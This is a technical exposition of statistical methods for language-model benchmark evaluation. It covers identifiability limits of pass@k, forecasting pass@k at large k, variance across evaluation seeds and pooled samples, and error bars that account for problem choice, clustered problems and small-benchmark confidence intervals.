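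The subset estimator is undefined here, because a group of 1,000 can't be chosen from 16 samples. Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950 to show that no other unbiased estimator can exist either. Any estimate is a function of the count c, and the probability of each count is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the estimate's expected value is also such a polynomial. But pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't agree for every p unless n is at least k.

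With a single sample, for example, an estimator of pass@2 has only two possible values, one for a failure and one for a success. Its expected value is therefore linear in p, so it cannot equal the true pass@2, 2p − p², for every p.

This rules out an unbiased estimate for one problem, but a benchmark has many problems. An evaluator who knew exactly how p is distributed over them could compute pass@k for every k. It seems reasonable to hope that an evaluator could learn this distribution from a large enough benchmark, even with few samples per problem.

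Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that this generally doesn't work. The simplest case uses the coin-flip and all-or-nothing models. With one sample per problem, both pass half the time, however many problems there are, but their pass@2 values are 75% and 50%.

Two samples per problem would tell those two models apart, but not the following three:

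| How p varies over the problems | True pass@2 | True pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on a quarter of problems, 2/3 on the rest | 67% | 75% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 1/3 on three quarters of problems, 1 on the rest | 67% | 99% |

In all three cases, an evaluator who draws two samples per problem will find no successes on a third of the problems, one success on a third, and two on a third. Testing more problems would only confirm these proportions. It would not reveal that a quarter of the problems are impossible for one model, while another would eventually solve every problem if sampled enough times.

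Singh and Singh state the result in terms of moments. The j-th moment of p is the average of p^j over the problems, so the first moment is the mean success probability. The chance of each count from 0 to n is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the complete distribution of counts contains exactly the same information as the first n moments. In the table, every row has first moment 1/2 and second moment 1/3, but the third and later moments differ between rows.

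Pass@k depends on the first k moments. The counts determine all of them if k is at most n, but otherwise leave moments n + 1 to k undetermined. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating the others requires more samples per problem.

The known moments still limit what the missing ones can be. For the counts in the table, pass@10 must lie between 75% and about 99%, and the first and last rows are the two extremes. Singh and Singh calculate such ranges for any even n by finding the two distributions that produce the extremes.

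The range sometimes shrinks to a single value. For example, if an evaluator with unlimited problems draws two samples on each and never finds exactly one success, p must be 0 or 1 on every problem, so pass@k is the same for all k. The theorem also assumes that the samples are independent and that the problems are random draws from a larger pool. For a fixed list of problems, each count depends on that problem's own p, but n samples measure that p only roughly, so this helps little in practice.

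### How wide the range is on real data

Most work on this question uses data from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who drew 10,000 samples per problem from several models for *Large Language Monkeys* and published the results. With that many samples, the subset estimator gives pass@1000 directly, so researchers can hide most of the samples, estimate pass@1000 from the rest, and compare the two estimates.

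Singh and Singh used four sets of these results. They treated each problem's success rate over the 10,000 samples as its true p, and calculated the exact distribution of success counts that an evaluator with unlimited problems of this kind would see at n = 16 or n = 64. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that fit that distribution. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

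| Model and problems | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Possible range from n = 16 | Possible range from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

From 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate (1 − pass@1000) is between 1.5 times the lowest (on CodeContests) and more than 2,600 times the lowest (for Llama-3-70B on MATH). In percentage points, however, pass@1000 is the most uncertain of the four on CodeContests, where it could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, it could be anywhere from 92% to almost 100%. The large ratios matter mainly to someone who needs to know how rare the remaining failures are.

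The uncertainty comes from problems that the model solves very rarely. The chance that all 16 samples fail is 92% for a problem with p = 1/200 and 99.9% for one with p = 1/20,000, so it is hard to tell the two apart from 16 samples. But in 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has only about a 5% chance of solving the second.

The ranges are much narrower at n = 64, but four examples don't show that 64 samples are always enough. The width depends on details that an evaluator can't easily judge. In a simulated benchmark of 128 problems, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest problems the same and changed only how easy the other 119 were. From 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate was about twice the lowest in one version and 27 times the lowest in another.

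The ranges in the table also assume unlimited problems. A benchmark of 128 problems gives only a rough estimate of the distribution of counts, which adds uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a simple 95% confidence interval that accounts for this and uses only the number of problems with no successes. For Llama-3-8B on MATH with n = 16, the interval typically runs from nearly zero to 42%. They describe it as deliberately coarse, and a method that used all the counts would do better.

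### What a forecast assumes

To get a single number for a k above n, the evaluator has to assume something about the problems that the samples can't show. One option is to assume that the pass@k curve has a simple shape. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows

coverage ≈ exp(a k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. The curves they measured rise steadily over a very long range. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The formula fits most of their models and tasks well, but it fits poorly for some, such as Llama-3-8B on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems that require formal proofs.

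Under this formula, the benchmark's average failure rate falls as a power of k when coverage is close to 1, even though the failure rate on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how both can be true. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have p below roughly 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the average failure rate is roughly proportional to 1/k^b. It falls slowly because some harder problems always remain unsolved.

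The paper also proves the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires a power-law distribution of p near zero. This explains an exception in earlier work on jailbreaking, where researchers try many versions of a harmful prompt until a model complies. For most models, the share of prompts that still failed fell as a power law. For Llama 3 8B Instruct it fell faster, because every prompt worked within the attempts allowed and there was no group of extremely hard ones.

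So we have good reason to expect power laws on benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty. However, the law depends on the distribution of p near zero, which a small number of samples doesn't reveal. Singh and Singh construct two distributions that give identical counts at n = 64, but one leads to a power law and the other eventually to an exponential fall.

The most common way to extrapolate pass@k to larger k is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, but Kazdan and colleagues list several problems with this method. The fit treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same counts and their variances differ. A power law may also appear only at large k. If so, a line fitted to small values of k will have the wrong slope. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

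Kazdan and colleagues model the problems instead of the curve. They assume that p varies across problems according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, so the number of successes on each problem follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The forecast failure rate at k is then B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the Beta function, which most statistical software can compute.

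They also divide the samples unevenly among problems. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Pass@k at large k depends mostly on the hard problems, so extra samples are more useful there. The subset estimator needs the number of attempts to be set in advance, but the Beta-Binomial model can handle this adaptive allocation.

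The researchers tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with 10,000 samples per problem for comparison. It forecast pass@k more accurately than the straight-line method or an earlier way of fitting a Beta distribution, which consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. On the real data, they couldn't separate the benefit of the uneven sampling from that of the better fit.

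A Beta distribution can fit the counts perfectly and still give the wrong forecast. In the earlier example with two samples per problem, a Beta distribution with α = β = 1 exactly matches the equal numbers of problems with zero, one and two successes. It forecasts a pass@10 of 91% in all three cases, but the true values are 75%, 91% and 99%. The Beta model also assumes that no problem is impossible, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited samples, their forecast may not reach the true pass@k if the Beta distribution matches the benchmark poorly.

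Singh and Singh tested the Beta-Binomial model on the same four sets of results, fitting it to the counts expected at n = 64. On GSM8K, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000, while the estimate from 10,000 samples was 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%. Even the bottom of that interval is at least 85 times the prediction. On the other three sets, the predicted failure rate was too high, by 4.5% to 29% relative to the top of the interval.

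The GSM8K error comes from a single problem, which Llama-3-70B solved in 13 of 10,000 samples. It solved each of the other 126 more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to 126 fairly easy problems puts almost no probability near p = 0.001, so it misses the problem that causes nearly all of the failures. The difference in pass@1000 is small, however. The forecast was 99.999% and the true value about 99.8%, a gap that many evaluators would ignore. Kazdan and colleagues did not include GSM8K in their tests.

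When so few failures remain, errors in the benchmark can also matter more than the choice of model. Brown and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B never reached full coverage on their GSM8K problems because one reference answer was wrong.

The estimated failure rate also depends on how zeros are handled. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 samples. Setting p to exactly 0 for all of them gives a failure rate of 71.3% at k = 1,000. Singh and Singh also tried adding half a success and half a failure to each problem's results, a standard way to allow for very small probabilities. This lowered the failure rate to 67.8%.

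Forecasts look more accurate when they extrapolate less far beyond the number of samples. Tironi and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard problems. For 104 combinations of model and benchmark, they tried to predict results at k = 60 from five of the 80 recorded attempts on each problem. They measured the error on pass^60 and on the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the plug-in method. On two collections of competition mathematics with far fewer problems, it was 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8.

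In the same experiment, the unbiased subset estimators were more accurate than the Beta mixtures in every comparison where k was no larger than the number of attempts. Tironi and colleagues recommend the subset estimators for that range and the mixtures for larger k. With five attempts on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the mixtures' 95% intervals for k = 60 were still 25 to 30 points wide.

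An evaluator can test a forecasting model before relying on it. With 64 samples per problem, they can fit it to 16 of them, predict pass@64, and compare the prediction with the direct estimate from all 64. If the error is large, they have good reason to reject the forecasting model. A small error supports forecasts slightly beyond 64 samples, but it is much weaker evidence for forecasts at k = 1,000, where the result may depend on problems that the language model solved in none of the samples.

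## Averaging over evaluation seeds

The unbiased formulas for pass@k and best-of-k are right on average, but an evaluator usually has only one set of samples, and the estimate from that set can be far off. The risk is greatest on small benchmarks. The AIME mathematics competition has only 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

An evaluator can reduce this error by repeating the evaluation with new seeds and averaging the scores. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems or the training run.

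### How far off one run can be

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent samples on each of M problems. A single sample on problem i passes with probability pᵢ, so its result has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging n samples divides this variance by n. The benchmark score is the sum of the M averages divided by M, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by M². Taking the square root gives the standard error:

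standard error = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n) / M.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same expression for a fixed benchmark. The term p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. On 30 problems, the standard deviation of a single run is therefore at most √(30 × 0.25)/30, or 9.1 percentage points.

Real benchmarks usually fall below this limit, because problems that the model almost always or almost never solves add little noise. If a benchmark has 30 problems, ten with p = 0, ten with p = 0.5 and ten with p = 0.9, the sum of p(1 − p) is 3.4 and one run has a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

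| Runs averaged | Error if p = 0.5 on all 30 problems | Error on the mixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

One run that draws 16 samples per problem gives as many samples as 16 runs that use different seeds and draw one each. For example, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses one fixed seed but draws 32 samples per problem. The random generator makes different draws for each sample, so the average score is as precise as an average over 32 separate runs.

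The evaluator doesn't know the true p values, but can estimate the standard error in two ways. One is to replace pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n with (c/n)(1 − c/n)/(n − 1) for each problem. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for the slight underestimate of the variance that comes from using observed success rates. A problem with three successes in eight samples contributes (3/8)(5/8)/7, or 0.033. The other way is to divide the standard deviation of the n run scores by √n. This is less precise because it uses only n numbers.

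Neither method works with a single run, which gives only one pass or failure per problem. But the evaluator can still use the score m from that run to calculate an upper limit on the standard error, which is about √(m(1 − m)/M).

### Twenty seeds on nine models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, drew attention to this problem. They found that some earlier papers had based their AIME 2024 scores on a single run and others on as many as 64. They then ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Six of the models had 1.5 billion parameters. These were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and five models that other groups had made from the distilled model by reinforcement learning.

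Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation across seeds as "ranging from 5 to 15 percentage points". If the samples are independent, the standard deviation can't reach 15 points, because its maximum is 9.1 points on AIME and 7.9 on AMC. The largest standard deviation they list for any model on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, and most are between 2 and 7.

The figure of 15 points makes more sense as the range, the gap between the best and worst runs, than as the standard deviation. Over 20 runs, the range is typically about 3.7 times the standard deviation, so a range of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. Even with that smaller standard deviation, two single runs of the same model could easily score 5 points apart.

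Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, found similar variation when they ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. They took its reported range of 30% to 70% from a smoothed curve, which exaggerates the extremes. Fifty runs with that standard deviation would typically span about 26 points.

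They also warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points. Given the standard deviation, two such averages would differ by at least 5 points about one time in six, and by at least 10 points less than one time in a hundred. Five runs are therefore too few to distinguish models with close scores.

### Temperature, hardware and software

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the evaluation settings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved some models' scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation between seeds. Changing top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points. Accuracy fell when they cut off long outputs or left out the prompt format a model expected.

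They recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p separately for each model. This can inflate the score if the evaluator reports the same runs used to make the choice. If 11 temperatures are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of the 11 scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Rerunning the evaluation with new seeds at the chosen temperature removes this bias.

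The hardware experiment used five computing clusters with different graphics processors. On AIME 2024, scores for one OpenRS model (made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B) varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and those for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B by 6 points. Some of this was probably sampling noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4.6 points even on identical hardware, but the 8-point spread is harder to explain by chance.

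The evidence on software is weaker. The team scored two models with two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy. One model got 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B got 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. These scores are averages over only three seeds, and the 4.5-point gap is less than twice its standard error.

### Re-testing published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning and their starting models under the same conditions, to check whether the published improvements were real. They used ten seeds on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three on larger benchmarks. The table shows gains over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The standard errors are calculated from the team's reported standard deviations and cover only sampling noise.

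| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 (standard error) | Gain on AIME 2025 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (2.9) | +0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

The re-test found no clear gain for any of the three OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR improved by about 8 points in both years.

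The researchers concluded that DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with robust improvements. Their results also give some evidence that FastCuRL and STILL-3 improved. FastCuRL's gain is more than twice its standard error in both years, and STILL-3's is in 2024. The researchers argued that most gains were insignificant because they fell within the range of the starting model's single-run scores. This test is too strict, because an average over ten runs is much more precise than a single run. However, all seven comparisons use the same ten runs of the starting model. If those runs happened to score low, every gain in the table is too large.

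Reinforcement learning worked better when it started from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to produce Oat-Zero raised accuracy on MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4% and on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 28.0%. On AIME 2025, however, accuracy rose only from 8.7% to 8.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as overfitting to older benchmarks. Averaging over more seeds would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have made the estimate of the AIME 2024 gain more precise.

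Some of the reported standard deviations are larger than independent sampling can explain. A small model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project scored 12.0% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three seeds. For 500 problems and an average score of 12%, the limit under independent sampling is 1.5 points, so something besides the random draws must have differed between those runs. Comparing the observed standard deviation with this limit is a quick way to find such faults.

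### Greedy decoding and coding agents

Outputs can vary between runs even with greedy decoding, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed, so repeated runs may still be useful. The variation may be larger for agents, which take many steps.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which unit tests check the agent's fix. They tested three models in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total.

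Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. It was higher in some pairs, but this may be due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

Temperature affected how soon two runs on the same task diverged. With the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the first difference typically came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both are very early in an attempt that can last thousands of tokens.

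In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero tried to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

Even if a greedy score is perfectly repeatable, it can also be far from the model's average score over outputs sampled at its normal settings. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature zero. In the same scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 1 and 63.8% at temperature zero.

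The scores of newer commercial models also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and revise 32 web applications, includes three runs of each closed model. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet and Opus differed by only 0.001 in the main results, so the benchmark can't rank them.

Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With ten runs, it goes from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *EvoWeb* also uses the population formula, which divides by the number of runs instead of one less, so with three runs its standard deviation is 18% smaller than the usual formula would give.

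### How many runs are enough

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the same difficulty in research on game-playing and robot-control systems, well before language models. Many researchers compared methods on only a few runs, and some of the improvements they reported were hard to distinguish from noise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks, because the variation in average AIME scores fell sharply as they increased the number of runs averaged from one to ten. But the standard error falls smoothly as 1/√n, with no threshold at ten, so the right number of seeds depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

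Suppose that two models each get n runs, and that single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

Bjarnason and colleagues use this kind of calculation for coding agents. The table compares their figures, for which σ = 1.5 points, with those for a 30-problem benchmark on which σ = 5 points.

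| True difference | Runs per model, coding agents (σ = 1.5) | Runs per model, AIME (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 393 |
| 2 points | 9 | 99 |
| 5 points | 2 | 16 |
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |

With ten runs per model on AIME, an evaluator can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, but not one of 2 or 3. A larger benchmark is usually better for studying small improvements, because repeating AIME's 30 problems hundreds of times would only show which model is better at those 30 problems.

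### Pass@k is noisier than the mean

Pass@k usually needs more samples than mean reward for the same precision. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Stepwise Think-Critique* with a model they trained to check its own reasoning after every step. They drew 128 samples per problem and divided them into 16 blocks of eight, each equivalent to a smaller evaluation. The figures after ± are the standard deviations between blocks.

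| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 27.7 ± 2.0 | 56.5 ± 5.5 |
| AMC 2023 (83-problem version) | 62.3 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.8 |

On AIME, pass@8 was almost three times as noisy as pass@1, even though both came from the same samples. Each block contributes eight results per problem to pass@1 but only one, a 0 or 1, to pass@8.

This affects how to read the paper's main results, which used one block of eight. On AIME 2024, the model scored 63.3% on pass@8 when it gave only its reasoning, and 56.7% when it also wrote out its checks. If both modes are about equally noisy, the standard deviation of the difference is about 8 points, which is larger than the 6.6-point gap. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the two modes reason about equally well.

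The average over all 16 blocks is much more precise than the score from any single block. Its standard error is a quarter of the figure after ±, which is 1.4 points for pass@8 on AIME.

### The variance of the pass@k estimator

Because the groups in the unbiased estimator overlap, the usual variance formula for independent results doesn't apply. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance. Writing q = 1 − p for the probability that a sample fails, the variance on one problem is

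Σ w(r) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)), with r running from 1 to k,

where w(r) = C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k).

Two randomly chosen groups of k samples have exactly r samples in common with probability w(r). They then contain 2k − r different samples in total, so the probability that every sample in both groups fails is q^(2k − r). If the groups shared no samples, it would be q^(2k). The difference between these probabilities is the covariance caused by the shared samples, and the formula averages it over all possible overlaps.

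When k = 1, two groups of one sample overlap only if they are the same sample, which happens with probability 1/n. The formula then reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the mean. When n = k, there is only one group, so the variance is q^k(1 − q^k), the variance of a single pass/fail result with failure probability q^k.

As n grows, two random groups share fewer samples (k²/n on average) and the variance falls. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator adds the variances of the problems, takes the square root and divides by M.

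### Pooling samples instead of averaging seeds

An evaluator with four seeds of eight samples each can estimate pass@8 by calculating it for each seed and averaging the four results, or by pooling all 32 samples and applying the unbiased estimator once. Both estimates are right on average, but pooling is more precise.

For a problem with p = 0.1, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.9^8, or 0.43. The pass@8 estimate from one seed therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.43 × 0.57), or 0.495, and the average over four seeds has half that, about 0.25. Pooling the 32 samples gives a standard deviation of 0.21. Matching this by averaging seeds takes about 44 samples.

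For example, if exactly two of the 32 samples pass, the average over the four seeds depends on which seeds the successes came from. It is 0.5 if they came from different seeds, because two of the four seeds then have a success, and 0.25 if they came from the same seed. The samples are interchangeable, so this difference is due to chance. Pooling the samples always gives 0.444, the average over all the ways the two successes could have been distributed among the seeds.

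The benefit depends on p:

| Success probability p | Standard deviation, four seeds averaged | Standard deviation, 32 samples pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.212 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.063 |

When successes are very rare, the 32 samples usually contain at most one. Both methods then give the same answer, 0 or 0.25, so pooling hardly helps. When there are several successes, pooling removes much more noise. Pooling doesn't change mean reward, because the average of four equal-sized averages equals the average of all 32 samples.

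Pooling is valid only if the four runs used the same model, settings and verifier. Comparing the four scores first is still useful, because a seed whose score differs greatly from the others can indicate a fault.

### When no sample passes

To calculate a standard error, evaluators usually substitute the observed success rate c/n for p in the formula. If no samples passed or all of them did, c/n is 0 or 1 and the estimated standard error is 0. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't mean the true probability is exactly 0 or 1.

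Suppose a model fails a problem in all 64 attempts. If its success probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^64, which is at least 5% for any p up to about 4.6%. So the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is about 4.6%, even though the calculated standard error is zero. For n attempts, all failed, the limit is approximately 3/n.

The possible error is larger for pass@k. After 64 failures, the estimate of pass@8 is 0 with a standard error of 0. But if p were 4.6%, the true pass@8 would be 31%.

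In the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.0 ± 0.0 on AIME 2024, with no correct answer in ten runs of 30 problems. After 300 failures, its average success probability across the benchmark could still be as high as 1%. This hardly matters when comparing pass@1 scores, but it matters more for a claim that the model can't solve any of the problems, because a 1% chance on each problem would mean a pass@100 of 63%.

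False zeros can also make it look as if training taught a model something new. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers and report that it then solved problems it had "never solved in 32 attempts" before training. On its own, such a result can be due to chance, because 32 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 8.9%.

Suppose that a benchmark has ten problems with p = 0.03 and that training changes nothing. In the first 32 attempts at each problem, the model will fail to solve about four of the ten. In another 32 attempts at each, it will solve two or three of those four. To check whether a problem is newly solvable, the evaluator can draw many more samples on it from the starting model. If 1,000 samples all fail, the upper limit on p falls to 0.3%.

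## Error bars for the choice of problems and for training runs

A small spread between evaluation seeds shows only that sampling noise is low. The choice of problems and the training run need their own error bars, which are often larger.

### Adding the choice of problems

Suppose that a benchmark's M problems are independent random draws from a large pool, and that the evaluator takes n samples on each. The success probability p has variance τ² across the pool. The score is the average of the M observed rates c/n, and it varies with both the problems drawn and the model's sampled answers to them.

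One source of uncertainty is sampling noise. For a fixed benchmark, its variance is the square of the standard error, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nM²). Averaging this over the sets of problems the evaluator might have drawn gives E[p(1 − p)]/(nM).

The other is the choice of problems. Even with unlimited samples, the score would be an average of M randomly chosen values of p, which has a variance of τ²/M. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

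variance of the score = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M.

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for agents. More samples per problem reduce only the sampling part, while more problems reduce both parts. The table shows the effect on a benchmark of 30 problems drawn from a pool in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² = 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] = 1/6.

| Samples per problem | Standard error for these 30 problems | Standard error for problems of this kind |
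|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

The middle column applies to claims about the benchmark itself, and the last column to claims about all problems of its kind. Taking more than 16 samples per problem hardly reduces the standard error in the last column. Spreading the same 480 samples over 480 different problems would reduce it from 5.6 points to 2.3.

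The standard error for the wider claim is the standard deviation of the observed rates c/n across problems, divided by √M. The observed rates already differ for both reasons, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the two parts separately.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent draws from the pool. Benchmark builders often choose problems deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that the formula may not apply in that case. More attempts at each problem can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

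### Treating every run as a new problem

The 400 results from 20 runs on each of 20 problems are not independent pieces of evidence. In November 2026, Milletarì and Kundu published a simulation of this case. They drew 20 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 20 runs at each, and got an average score of 0.4825.

The correct standard error for tasks of this kind is 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives 0.025, so the 95% interval extends 5 points either side of the score instead of 14, and would contain the task pool's true average only about half of the time. As the number of runs per task increased to 100, the standard error that assumes independent runs kept shrinking, but the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

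The pooled figure is also wrong for a claim about these 20 tasks alone. The standard error from sampling noise is 0.020, and the pooled figure is larger because it also includes some of the variation between tasks.

### Problems that share a source

Benchmarks often contain groups of related problems. GSM-Symbolic, for example, produces many versions of a grade-school mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from this benchmark and measured how much the score of a small Qwen mathematics model varied between draws.

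| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

Every row uses 100 problems, and the ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row. But a model that solves one version of a problem usually solves the others, so ten versions provide little more information than one.

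Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the score. It equals 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of problems per source and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between sources. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten versions per template should multiply the variance by 7.7 and the standard deviation by 2.8. The measured ratio of standard deviations was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes a large pool of templates. The 100-template draws used up much of the pool, which made their scores unusually stable. A version of the formula that corrects for this predicted the ratio almost exactly.

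The effect is weaker when tasks from the same source are less alike. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and differences between repositories typically account for only about 3% of the variance in results. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories, instead of 40 tasks at random, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The standard remedy is to treat each source, rather than each problem, as one independent unit, which requires a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% of the time with 10. With a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because the data contain no information about differences between repositories.

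Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This worked well for pass@1, where the wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For pass@16 with ten templates, they contained it only 76% of the time.

### Intervals on small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred problems. In the paper's simulations with 100 problems and one result per problem, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

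This error is modest compared with the one from pooling runs, but it gets worse with smaller benchmarks and extreme scores. If a model solves 28 of 30 problems, the usual interval runs from 84% to 102%, though no score can exceed 100%. If it solves all 30, the interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which for an observed success rate m on M problems is

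[m + z²/(2M) ± z√(m(1 − m)/M + z²/(4M²))] / (1 + z²/M), with z = 1.96.

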